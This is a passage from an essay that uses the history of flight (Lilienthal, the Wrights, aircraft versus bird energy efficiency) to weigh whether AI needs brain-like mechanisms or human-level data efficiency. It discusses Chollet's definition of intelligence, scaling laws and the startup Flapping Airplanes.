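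Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, took more from birds than Cayley did, and measured what he took. He and his brother Gustav were fascinated by storks as boys, and according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* they built an unsuccessful glider when they were fourteen and thirteen. From 1878 Otto studied air pressure and lift in a workshop at his home. Birds' wings curve slightly from front to back, and he put flat and curved surfaces on a rotating arm to find out how much lift the curve added. He published the results in 1889 in *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*, where, Harvey and colleagues say, the classic equation for the lift coefficient first appeared. In the form that experimenters of the time used, it was:

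lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

Here k is a constant that reflects the density of air, and the lift coefficient depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. Lilienthal got the curved shape from birds, but a designer needed his measurements to work out how large a wing to build.

Lilienthal had less success when he copied how birds propel themselves. After flying the first successful hang gliders, he tried to add flapping wings and a small engine, which Harvey and colleagues call an unhelpful distraction from the propeller designs that eventually worked. He died in 1896 after losing control of a glider that he balanced by shifting his weight.

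### What the Wrights said about birds

News of Lilienthal's death drew the Wright brothers' attention to flight. In May 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution to ask for reading material. In that letter, which an online museum reproduces as *Information, Please*, he called birds "the most perfectly trained gymnasts in the world". He thought people might never equal them.

The brothers soon decided that the unsolved problem was balance, which birds were obviously good at. Wilbur later testified that they had thought strong wings and light motors "sufficiently worked out to present no serious difficulty". Tom Crouch quotes this testimony in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*.

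A letter of 13 May 1900, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, is the strongest evidence that the Wrights learned something specific from birds. Chanute was an engineer who had experimented with gliders and collected other people's results. Wilbur told him that buzzards tipped by a gust seemed to right themselves "by a torsion of the tips of the wings". The bird twists one tip up and the other down, so the air pushes the two sides unequally and rolls the body level. Wilbur wrote of the glider he was planning, "I make use of the torsion principle". He also concluded that birds "use more positive and energetic methods of regaining equilibrium" than Lilienthal's shifting of weight.

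Orville gave a very different account. Years later, he said he could think of nothing original that he and Wilbur had learned from birds, according to *The Critical Twist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1989). Learning the secret of flight from them was "a good deal like learning the secret of magic from a magician". Once you know the trick, he explained, you see things you missed before.

Wilbur's letter deserves more weight than anything either brother said later. He wrote it before they were famous, to a man he had never written to before, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate what he had learned from buzzards. From 1909 the brothers were suing competitors for infringing their patent, and had to defend the originality of their control system against claims that others had thought of it first. They were also recalling events from ten years earlier.

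Yet the letter doesn't show whether the observations of buzzards came before the idea. In their testimony the brothers dated the idea of setting the left and right wings at different angles to June 1899, and the passages Crouch quotes don't connect it with birds. Orville proposed mounting the wings on axles joined by gears, but Wilbur thought the gears would be too heavy. In July, alone in the bicycle shop, Wilbur twisted a small cardboard box and saw that a pair of wings, one above the other, could twist in the same way without losing their stiffness. He flew a kite built this way around the end of the month, more than nine months before he wrote to Chanute.

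Wilbur did tell a story in which the idea began with a bird. According to *Inkling of Idea*, another page from the museum, he saw a pigeon manoeuvre too quickly to be doing it by shifting its weight. Ornithologists at the time disagreed about whether birds steered that way. In a passage quoted in *Warped Experiment*, he guessed at another explanation, saying the thought came to him that "possibly" the bird had adjusted the tips of its wings. In the letter to Chanute, too, he reports seeing buzzards recover their balance and infers that they did it by twisting their wings. He had also read a book by James Bell Pettigrew that described how wings twist like a screw. Pettigrew was mostly interested in thrust and lift, but Wilbur saw that the same motion could be used for control.

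This partly reconciles the brothers' accounts. Someone watching a pigeon turn would learn nothing about balance unless they already had a question about it. Wilbur had the question, and birds probably suggested an answer to him or at least gave him confidence in it. The brothers had to work out for themselves how to build it. They also had to solve a problem caused by twisting the wings, which tended to make their gliders slew and slip sideways. They added fixed vertical fins at the back and then turned these into a movable rudder, which no bird has.

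Wilbur thought there were limits to what anyone could learn by watching. In his 1901 speech to Chicago engineers, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he compared learning to fly to learning to ride a difficult horse. A person can study the horse from a fence or get on it, and most good riders learn by getting on. He advised anyone who wanted perfect safety to "sit on a fence and watch the birds", but said anyone who really wanted to learn should mount a machine (quoted in the Historical Snaps blog post *Wilbur Wright Quote On Learning Through Experience*, 2024). His letter to Chanute similarly complained that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

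Watching birds also did not solve the brothers' next problem, lift. They had assumed that wings were well understood, but their 1900 glider's performance differed markedly from what published data had led them to expect, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Orville (2024). The larger glider they built in 1901 was worse. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of about two hundred model wings.

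One source of error was the constant k in the lift equation. Experimenters had long used a value of 0.005 (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour), which came from eighteenth-century work on windmills. The Wrights arrived at about 0.0033. With the old value, a designer who expected a wing to lift 300 pounds would get about 200. Lilienthal's table of coefficients was reasonably sound, but he had measured a wing of one shape and the Wrights had applied his figures to another. They also found in their wind tunnel that long, narrow wings worked better than short, broad ones. Soaring seabirds have long, narrow wings too, but the brothers chose theirs based on the measurements.

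In a letter described by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Orville Wright called the early glider trials at Kitty Hawk the "laboratory work" that made the powered machine possible. That description is right for lift, but Zador and colleagues can fairly claim that studying birds contributed something to the first aeroplane's balance.

### Borrowing a principle without the mechanism

Defenders of the flight analogy can fairly reply that taking a principle from birds is not the same as imitating them. In the abstract of a 2019 talk at Auburn University, Ford said that the Wrights were not trying to mimic bird flight and that they asked about lift and stability, not flapping or feathers. That is compatible with Wilbur's letter, since he watched buzzards with a question about stability in mind.

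Aircraft designers kept the principle behind birds' wing-twisting but moved further from the way birds apply it. A buzzard twists its wing tips with muscles. The Wrights first planned to twist the whole structure by sliding one end of the upper wing forward and the other back. Robert Esnault-Pelterie, a French experimenter who heard about their system, decided that twisting would weaken the wings, so he kept them rigid and added small moving surfaces instead. These became ailerons, which most aeroplanes still use. Ailerons look nothing like a buzzard's wing tips, but both work by giving one side more lift than the other.

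The same distinction came up when the Wrights sued Glenn Curtiss, a rival manufacturer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Curtiss maintained that they could patent their particular mechanism but not the principle behind it, which they hadn't discovered. A federal appeals court upheld their patent in 1914.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish biomimetic designs, which copy a biological model, from "bio-informed" designs, which start from an underlying biological principle and need not look like the animal. Biomimetic flight has a poor record. People sketched and built flapping machines for centuries, but no human-powered one flew straight and level until the *Snowbird* in 2010, which had a wingspan of 32 metres and owed little to birds. Flapping also becomes impractical at large sizes, because the loads on the wings and the mechanism grow too great. Copying birds faithfully would therefore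 have worked worst for machines meant to carry people.

So George, Lake and colleagues, and Zador and colleagues could be right about the history without undermining the mechanism claim, because none of them proposes copying the brain. Zador and colleagues want researchers to abstract its principles, and Lake and colleagues prefer to understand the mind's "software" before its "hardware".

The efficiency claim is even further from what the Wrights borrowed, because twisting a wing tip keeps a flyer level but does not make it efficient. In 1900 Wilbur thought that man "can more reasonably hope to equal birds in knowledge" than to match nature's machinery. He expected the machine to be inferior and hoped that skill would make up for it. Kokotajlo argues almost the reverse, that a powerful engine can make up for missing insight.

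Wilbur later took an interest in how efficiently birds fly. In 1905 he wrote to Chanute again and estimated that a machine could carry at most about 75 pounds per horsepower at thirty miles an hour. He saw little room for improvement, but added that he and Orville would have to revise their views if someone proved that birds did "very much better". By then the brothers had been flying under power for more than a year without knowing how their machine's efficiency compared with a bird's.

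The reply is weaker when applied to AI, however. The Wrights could borrow a solution for balance and ignore economy because the two were separate problems in flight, but they may not be separate in learning. George most wants to borrow the brain's inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that let a learner draw conclusions from little evidence. He thinks evolution found assumptions specific enough to make learning quick and general enough to keep it versatile. If he is right, the principle most worth borrowing is also what makes human learning efficient, and an engineer who borrowed it would get the efficiency too. The buzzard example doesn't show whether a machine needs that efficiency to surpass people.

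### Is there an aerodynamics of intelligence?

Engineers can borrow a principle only if they can tell it apart from the details. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Josh Tenenbaum, one of Lake's co-authors, says that people who understand aerodynamics can build planes, rockets and balloons, so "you're not just reproducing big birds". He wants the study of the mind to yield general principles like those of aerodynamics.

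By the end of 1901 the Wrights could predict roughly how much a glider would lift before they built it. A comparable theory of intelligence would let researchers use a learner's design and experience to predict how well it will perform a given task. They could then predict how a brain would perform without some feature, such as its chemical messengers, and find out whether that feature matters to intelligence, as the curve of a wing matters to lift, or can be left out, as feathers were in aircraft.

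AI has no such theory. Lake and colleagues quote Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1974 that he drew no boundary between explaining human thought and designing an intelligent machine, because neither field had theories good enough to make the separation useful. They add that knowing which details of the brain matter requires a computational theory. Nearly half a century after Minsky, Zador and colleagues call identifying those details the greatest challenge for their programme.

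The closest thing AI developers have to Lilienthal's table is a set of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs. They predict how a language model's average error in predicting text will fall as the network and its training text grow. Like the table, they rest on careful measurement of one family of designs and are a good guide to other members of that family. The Wrights went wrong when they applied Lilienthal's figures to a wing of a different shape, and a scaling law fitted to today's networks is just as unreliable for a network with a very different, perhaps more brain-like, design. Scaling laws also predict average error, which does not translate directly into a forecast of particular skills.

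The lack of a theory of intelligence strengthens the case for studying brains, because people who don't know which parts matter have reason to look closely at the one example that works. Hayes and Ford made the same point about the early imitators of birds. But AI doesn't necessarily have to wait for a theory. When the Wrights flew, mathematicians were only beginning to work out why a wing produces lift, and the brothers relied on tables of measurements.

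Much of the theory of flight came from people who worked on machines, and biologists borrowed it. In 1968, Colin Pennycuick, a zoologist and former Royal Air Force pilot, adapted helicopter theory to explain how birds fly. If research on intelligence follows the same course, researchers may learn how brains work partly by building and testing artificial networks. That would be a reason to study machines and brains together, and to be wary of any claim that one has to come first.

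Engineers still learn from birds, and a recent example involves machine learning. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2022 study which found that hawks swooping up to a perch follow flight paths that keep the distance between the stall and the perch as short as possible. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, which is dangerous far from the perch but harmless just in front of it. Harvey and colleagues suggest that engineers could use minimising the distance from stall to perch as an objective function for autonomous aircraft that learn to perch by reinforcement learning, including aircraft that look little like birds. George's imaginary researcher went wrong by choosing an objective function without looking at birds, whereas this one would come from them. The aircraft would still have to learn the manoeuvre, and their designers could not tell from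 the objective alone how many attempts that would take.

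## The case that efficient learning is the ability that counts

The other critics of the argument can accept its account of what the Wrights learned from buzzards. They object that learning quickly is a large part of intelligence, while burning little fuel was never a large part of flying. Some base this objection on what the word "intelligence" ought to mean, and others on the work that matters most, which may give a slow learner too little practice.

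### Intelligence as a rate

The most developed definition of this kind comes from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill across a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of those tasks. Each term has a fairly exact meaning:

- Skill is the average score that the learner's finished solution gets in test situations.
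- Scope is the set of tasks under consideration, each weighted by how much we value it.
- Priors are the useful information about a task that the learner has before it starts.
- Experience is the useful information, new to the learner, that it receives in training.
- Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution has to go beyond the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training.

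Chollet measures the last three by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long, but a programmer who could copy from the learner's starting state would have to write only 900. The learner's priors for that task are then 100 out of 1,000, or 0.1. If we leave out some averaging, the formula for a single task is:

intelligence = value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

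Suppose two learners reach the same skill at the same task. Value and skill are both 1, generalization difficulty is 0.6, and each learner has priors of 0.1. The quick learner needs 0.3 units of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The slow learner needs to see the same information many times before it absorbs it. Chollet counts every repetition it still learns from, so its experience might come to 3.9 and its score to 0.6 ÷ 4, or 0.15. On this definition, the quick learner is ten times as intelligent as the equally skilled slow one.

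Experience in this sense includes only text that is relevant to the task and adds to what the learner already knows. So Qwen3 isn't 360,000 times less intelligent than a child just because it was trained on 360,000 childhoods of text. Some people compare pretraining with evolution, which treats pretraining as something the model inherits. That doesn't make the model more intelligent by Chollet's measure, because it moves the text from experience to priors, and Chollet divides by both.

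On this definition, the analogy with flight compares the wrong things. A learner that needs twice as much experience to acquire the same skill is less intelligent, because experience is part of the calculation, whereas fuel consumption is not part of how we measure an airliner's speed. Chollet treats energy separately, as one of several other kinds of efficiency that someone might add to the formula.

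Chollet also locates intelligence in the process that produces a skill. If an engineer writes a program to solve one particular puzzle from an IQ test, the intelligence is the engineer's, and the program just records the result. For a neural network, the process is the network together with its training procedure, and the trained network is the product. An aircraft is also a product, so by this reasoning its speed is evidence of how clever its designers were. Chollet thinks we miss the distinction because skill and intelligence go together in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that they could have used to learn many other things, but a chess program may play well without that ability.

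Still, a definition can't refute the conclusion that AI can exceed human competence without learning efficiently. Chollet could accept that conclusion and deny only that such a machine would be more intelligent than people. He says he isn't offering the "one true" definition, and he quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a machine that succeeded everywhere would be highly intelligent however much text it had needed. I largely agree with one speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, who doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills is all we mean by intelligence but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

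The definition matters more if skill that comes from large amounts of data is worse than skill acquired quickly. Chollet argues that it is, because it breaks down when conditions change. As an extreme example, he describes a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each. In a new situation, it plays the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples, the table could master the game, but it would be useless for anything else. He also cites OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

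The comparison with a lookup table fits today's systems much less well than it fits OpenAI Five, which learned a single game. Language models can pick up some new tasks from examples in their input, and in 2026 they improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzle test that Chollet published with his definition. But as Frank (2023) pointed out, this flexibility appears to emerge only after very large amounts of training data, while children show it with far less.

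*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that developers still pay to add skills to their models more or less one at a time. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes for work as specific as securities filings or polished Word documents. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. Patel concludes that developers have greatly widened the range of training data but may have done little to make models learn more from each piece of it.

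He also cites a report that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He reasons that a developer can extract data from a rival's model by questioning it but can't extract the rival's training methods, so progress must come from data. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because companies that are behind also read published research, hire people from their rivals and buy better chips. They might catch up quickly even if methods mattered a great deal.

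### Work that gives a slow learner too little practice

The argument from scarce data concludes that slow learners will lack certain kinds of competence, so it should interest even someone who doesn't care what we call intelligence. Kokotajlo sketched this argument, following Cotra. Call centres and truck driving produce plenty of data, he wrote, but machines that did only such work would not transform the world. Machines that managed corporations, led armies, designed new chips or wrote papers on AI theory might. Such work offers few past cases to learn from, results come slowly and mistakes can be ruinous. By the time a slow learner had enough experience, its skills would be obsolete or it would have made many serious mistakes.

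Suppose a job yields one clear result a month, as decisions about launching products might, and a learner needs 10,000 results to do it well:

10,000 results ÷ 12 results a year ≈ 833 years

If results arrive once a month, a person who needs fifty is ready in a little over four years. The slow learner, which needs 10,000, is worse off still if the world keeps changing. If each result loses half its value as a guide every five years, a learner that receives one a month approaches a ceiling of about 87 results' worth of current experience, because old results eventually lose value as fast as new ones add it. The slow learner will therefore never have the equivalent of 10,000, while the person still gets to fifty after about six years. The slow learner's mistakes also add up to a billion dollars if one in ten of its 10,000 decisions loses a million.

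An obvious solution is to use many copies. A developer could put the same model to work in a thousand companies and train it on all their results. It would have its 10,000 results in ten months, before they were much out of date. No person can learn from a thousand careers at once. The mistakes would still cost a billion dollars in total, but each company would lose only a million.

This works for jobs that many organisations do in much the same way, but not where there are only a handful of cases. Nobody can fight a thousand wars to prepare for the next one, or found a thousand new sciences for practice. A simulation could supply as many wars as anyone wanted, but the results would be useful only if it was accurate, and building an accurate simulation requires much of the knowledge the learner is supposed to gain from it.

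Nearly all of the argument depends on the figure of 10,000, which is an assumption. A model that had already read most of what people have written about business might need only a few hundred results, or a few dozen. Kokotajlo's sketch contains no measurements that would help determine the number.

Patel thinks that models learn slowly even after pretraining. He writes that a pretrained model needs something like a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, though an educated person doesn't. A person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, but AI still can't perform complex, open-ended tasks with robots after millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. A teenager learns to drive with about twenty hours of practice. Patel estimates that even if we count all sixteen years of growing up as preparation, the teenager has used at most a thousandth of the data that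 Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

The robots are the best of these examples. Driving counts partly against him, because companies eventually gathered enough data for driverless taxis, which now carry passengers in several cities. This still fits the argument from scarce data, because driving is one of the tasks with plenty of data in Kokotajlo's sketch.

Kokotajlo's sketch also has to show that larger networks won't solve the problem soon. Networks do learn from less data as they grow, but in the sketch the trend leaves them short of people even when they are a few orders of magnitude bigger. Patel offers a calculation in support. It uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to a large set of language models in 2022:

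average error = fixed minimum + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connections in the network, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. Size and data contribute separate terms to the error. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between them, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. If N then becomes infinite, the size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the error. D can then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. He estimates that models need thousands to millions of times more data than people, so an infinitely large network would close only a small part of the gap.

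This is strong evidence that size alone won't close the gap, at least with networks of the present design. But the formula describes how well a network trained from scratch on text can predict more text. A machine that was learning to run a company would be adding one skill to many others, and the formula doesn't cover how quickly large models can do that. One reader of the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* conceded in a comment that it is at least coherent to think of brains as language models with a hundred trillion parameters that learn from less data because they are so big. If Patel's calculation carries over to brains, size can explain only a small part of why they need less data.

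### Flapping Airplanes

Flapping Airplanes, a research company in San Francisco, takes its name from the dispute over birds and aircraft. The brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it with Aidan Smith, and it launched in January 2026 with $180 million of seed funding. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) gives its valuation as $1.5 billion. The company wants to build models that learn from far less data. It estimates that people are between 100,000 and 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*.

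*Flapping Airplanes*, a startups.gallery directory entry that seems to repeat the company's own description, gives the reasoning behind the estimate. According to the entry, current systems train on essentially all of accessible history, whereas people exceed those systems' capabilities after seeing at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood.

These inputs give a lower ratio than the estimate. If "a few billion" means three billion, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are only 12,000 times as many. A ratio of 100,000 would require 300 trillion tokens, and a ratio of a million would require ten times that. Patel's figures give ratios from 50,000 to more than a million. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, and estimates that the largest training runs use tens to hundreds of trillions.

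A few billion may just be a very cautious ceiling. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, which it calls ludicrously high, and still reaches only 105 million words by age four. Or the company may have counted people's greater capability as extra efficiency. It seems to expect argument about the figure, since its website gives a special email address for people who disagree, according to IQ.wiki's *Flapping Airplanes*.

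Some people dispute such comparisons. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) questions whether a three-year-old has had less data than a language model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The answer depends heavily on whether we count what people see and hear. Patel allows that the senses might raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 100 billion, the ratio of Qwen3's training text to the person's total falls to 360.

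Patel doesn't think we should count all sensory input, because blind people and deaf people miss a great deal of it and are just as intelligent as everyone else. This shows that people can do without one sense or another, but a blind child still hears and handles things, so it doesn't show that they could do without sensory experience altogether. The essay *LLM catapult* gives a better reason, that raw sensory input is extremely repetitive. Someone who looks at a screen all afternoon receives an enormous stream of signals and learns very little from most of them. Most of that stream also wouldn't count as experience by Chollet's measure.

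The company's name suits its aim, since a flapping aeroplane is neither a bird nor a Boeing 787. It wants AI to use data as efficiently as a brain does, but The Decoder reports that it is considering new loss functions (the formulas that score a network's errors) and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the method used to adjust networks to reduce those errors. Neither has to come from neuroscience. So the company could accept the mechanism claim while doubting the efficiency claim. Asher Spector has said that if AI has been hard to integrate into the economy, it is because models are much less data-efficient than people. IQ.wiki lists Karpathy among the company's advisers, which fits his wish for ghosts that learn better and store less knowledge.

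The company's investors make larger claims. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn wrote for the investment firm Sequoia Capital that AI developers have run out of internet text and that data, not computing power, now limits them. *Better Wings*, from the investment firm GV (formerly Google Ventures), predicts that the next leap will not come from a bigger cluster of computers. Both firms were announcing an investment that will pay off if they are right, so their confidence is not much evidence. GV also mentions that firms which backed the leading AI companies are backing this one too, but investors might well do that if they didn't know which approach would win. Developers also have sources of data beyond existing internet text. According to Patel, they now pay experts to write new text and use computing power to have models attempt problems that a program can check.

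People with no announced stake in the company share some of the concern. Gu, in *More learning, less data*, argues that human learning proves a more efficient combination of algorithm, objective and network design exists, and that researchers have ignored the problem because scaling worked so well. This is a good reason to think that machines could learn more efficiently, but it doesn't show whether they need to. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher who is seeking funding for a rival company, wants models that need a hundred times less data and keep learning from experience, which he considers essential for artificial general intelligence.

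A hundredfold improvement would be enormous, though by Flapping Airplanes' estimate it would still leave people at least a thousand times ahead. In a January interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), Smith said that the company would put research before revenue and release some of its work soon. He also suspected that a model that learned from less data might be no smaller than today's and could be larger. According to IQ.wiki, the company was keeping its projects and methods secret as of early February. Its estimate compares quantities of data, and engineers would have to build a working model to find out how much of the difference they can remove.

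### Competence, however a machine acquires it

Defenders of the original argument reply, with some force, that people value or fear a machine for what it can do, however it learned. A system that can find the flaws in a bank's software will do the same damage whether it learned from a hundred examples or a hundred million, and one that can do an accountant's work will have the same effect on accountants.

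Patel, who emphasizes the data gap, also gives the economic side of this answer. He imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train that person, because even a trained programmer can work on only one project at a time. But a developer can train a model once and run it in billions of sessions. If a skill costs a billion dollars to train and the model uses it in two billion sessions, training adds fifty cents to the cost of each session. The developer can therefore afford very inefficient training if enough people want the skill.

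Chollet concedes much of this. He calls skill at a task a "perfectly appropriate and effective measure of success" when the task itself is the goal. He objects to that measure when the goal is a system that can handle situations its makers didn't foresee, or that people can put to other uses. Kokotajlo adds that AI could transform the world without matching people at everything. Very powerful tools for research and development might do it, as might a system inferior to people in some respects and vastly superior in others.

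This is enough for anyone concerned with consequences to set aside the objection based on what intelligence means. It doesn't answer the argument from scarce data, which is about skills that a slow learner can't acquire. How much valuable work depends on such skills is a factual question, and Patel thinks the answer varies from job to job. He thinks the work of bank tellers and travel agents was predictable enough to automate long ago. He thinks software engineers deal every day with problems quite far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than when he was writing.

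AI companies hope to get around this difficulty by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers discover how to learn efficiently. Patel describes this plan without deciding whether it can work. In his sketch, Kokotajlo lists writing papers on AI theory among the jobs that offer a slow learner too little data, which would make the plan circular. But much AI research supplies plenty of data, because an experiment on a small network can return a score within hours and a company can run thousands of them at once. It is harder to get practice at judging which methods that work in small networks will also work in the largest ones, because each test takes a full training run, and even the richest companies can afford only a few.

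## Whether aircraft are less efficient than birds

Critics of the argument have mostly not challenged its premise that aircraft use far more energy than birds for the flying they do. Kokotajlo relied on that premise in answering the objection about slow learning, using figures from a comparison by AI Impacts (2020), a group that studies what to expect from future AI. Aircraft are far less efficient than birds by one of the comparison's two measures, but nearly as efficient by the other.

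AI Impacts originally compared two animals with nine machines, hoping that the record of evolution and engineers in flight would hint at how artificial minds will compare with natural ones. Its first measure, distance per energy, is how many metres a flyer covers on a kilojoule. Its second, transport efficiency, is mass times distance moved per unit of energy, so a score of 1 kg·m/J means that one joule moves one kilogram one metre. Four of the results were:

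| Flyer | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Transport efficiency (kg·m/J) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.08–0.18 | 0.022–0.061 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |

*Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the comparison, gives the result as "Evolution mostly won." Measured only by distance travelled per unit of energy, evolution won overwhelmingly. On one kilojoule, about the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, a monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres with help from the wind. An albatross would go 240 metres and a 747 about two millimetres.

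But distance per unit of energy depends mostly on size. The 747 uses over 100,000 times as much energy per kilometre as the albatross, and it weighs tens of thousands of times as much. The Wright Flyer flies about sixty times as far as the 747 on the same energy, even though aircraft design has improved since 1903. A better match for the albatross is the *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on about a gallon of fuel. AI Impacts' figures imply that it weighed five kilograms at most, a little less than a small albatross. It covered 32 metres per kilojoule, so the albatross flies 7.5 times as far on the same energy.

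Taking weight into account also removes most of the difference between the albatross and the 747. The albatross is still 1.7 times as efficient if we compare its lowest score with the 747's highest, and 7.7 times as efficient if we compare its highest with the 747's lowest. AI Impacts rounds this range to between 2 and 8. On middle estimates, the 747 is about three times as efficient as the butterfly.

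All these numbers are rough. Fernandez, in *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400*, starts from 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, or 474 megajoules per kilometre at 44 megajoules per kilogram. The 747's score is a range only because its mass is uncertain, and could be anywhere from its empty weight to its maximum take-off weight. The butterfly's score is less certain, because it uses another species' metabolic rate and because AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) describes its sources as confusing. AI Impacts calls the whole comparison weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, partly because neither optimised only for energy efficiency.

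### Why a jumbo jet and a seabird can score alike

A 300-tonne aircraft and a nine-kilogram bird are within a factor of ten of each other in efficiency. The British physicist David MacKay explained why in a chapter on flight, available online as Life Itself's *Planes II*. The core of his model uses only a little mechanics.

Drag in level flight is weight (mass times g) divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, and the work of pushing the flyer along is drag times distance. An engine turns only part of its fuel's energy into useful work, so the energy it uses is:

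energy = (mass × g × distance) ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency)

Transport efficiency is mass times distance divided by energy, so mass and distance cancel:

transport efficiency = (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency) ÷ g

The same formula applies to birds, with muscles in place of an engine. The University of British Columbia's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* derives the same result from an airliner in a glide. If it travels 20 metres forward for every metre it sinks, its lift-to-drag ratio is 20. Moving each kilogram one metre then takes g ÷ 20, or about half a joule, before engine losses.

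MacKay gives a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 for an early 747 and an efficiency of about one third for jet engines. The formula then gives 18 ÷ 3 ÷ 9.8, or 0.61 kg·m/J, the same as AI Impacts' middle estimate for the 747-400. UBC's *Air Transport* reports an operating figure for the larger Airbus A380 that converts to 0.63.

Size would still matter if larger flyers had better lift-to-drag ratios, but MacKay's model explains why they need not. A flyer has to overcome two kinds of drag. Ordinary air resistance grows with the square of its speed. The drag that comes from pushing air downwards to stay up shrinks with the square of its speed, because a faster flyer meets more air each second and can push it down more gently. Total drag is lowest at the speed where the two are equal, and at that speed:

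drag ÷ weight = √(drag coefficient × frontal area ÷ wingspan²)

The drag coefficient depends mainly on how streamlined the flyer is. Doubling every dimension quadruples both the frontal area and the square of the wingspan, so the result does not change, but the best speed does. The model predicts best speeds of 540 miles per hour for a 747 and 32 for an albatross, close to their real cruising speeds. However, a cruising 747 needs about 50% more thrust than the model predicts.

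The model also implies that a bird and an aircraft can fly about equally far if they start with the same share of their mass as fuel, because fat and jet fuel hold about the same energy per kilogram. With nearly half its mass as fuel, either should fly about 13,000 kilometres. The records MacKay cites are 16,560 kilometres for a 747 and 11,000 for a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that crosses the Pacific by flapping. Winds may have helped both, but the similar distances are still good evidence that jets and flapping birds are about equally energy-efficient for their weight.

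AI Impacts noticed in 2020 that transport efficiencies fell in a narrow band and suspected that the band was natural for some reason. The formula explains the band, because MacKay's examples have lift-to-drag ratios between 12 (a common tern) and 20 (an albatross), and jet engines and muscles don't differ greatly in efficiency. He expects little further progress in airliners' efficiency. Two proposed improvements, blending the body and wing and sucking air through tiny holes in the wing, would each save less than 10% of the energy.

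Transport efficiency doesn't favour aircraft by counting their own structure as load, because it counts a bird's body too. If we counted only cargo, the score of a full 747 freighter would fall by about two thirds, since only about a third of its weight is cargo. The score of an albatross would fall further, because it carries little besides itself.

### How much of the albatross's lead comes from the wind

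The formula gives reason to doubt the albatross's score. Multiplying the score's middle estimate of 2.2 kg·m/J by g gives about 21.6, which should equal the bird's lift-to-drag ratio times its muscle efficiency. If the lift-to-drag ratio is 20, as in MacKay's table, the muscles would have to be 108% efficient, but real muscle turns only about a quarter of the energy it uses into work.

The rest comes from the wind. Air moves more slowly near the sea's surface than higher up, and an albatross gains energy by repeatedly climbing and diving between the slower and faster air. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, counted only the bird's own energy. Fernandez divided an average ground speed of 12 metres per second by a metabolic rate of about 50 watts, 2.35 times the resting rate. AI Impacts acknowledges that its scores leave out the energy flyers gain from air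 currents.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In still air, a bird with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and muscles that are 25% efficient would score:

20 × 0.25 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 0.5 kg·m/J

This is less than a quarter of the albatross's middle score and slightly below the 747's. On these assumptions, the wind accounts for the albatross's entire lead. The calculation slightly favors the bird because it leaves out the energy the bird needs to stay alive, which Fernandez's figure includes.

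Soaring also raises the butterfly's score. For its higher estimate, AI Impacts assumes that the butterfly soars on rising air 85% of the time. If it cruised under its own power throughout, the same inputs would give about 0.09 kg·m/J, roughly a seventh of the 747's score.

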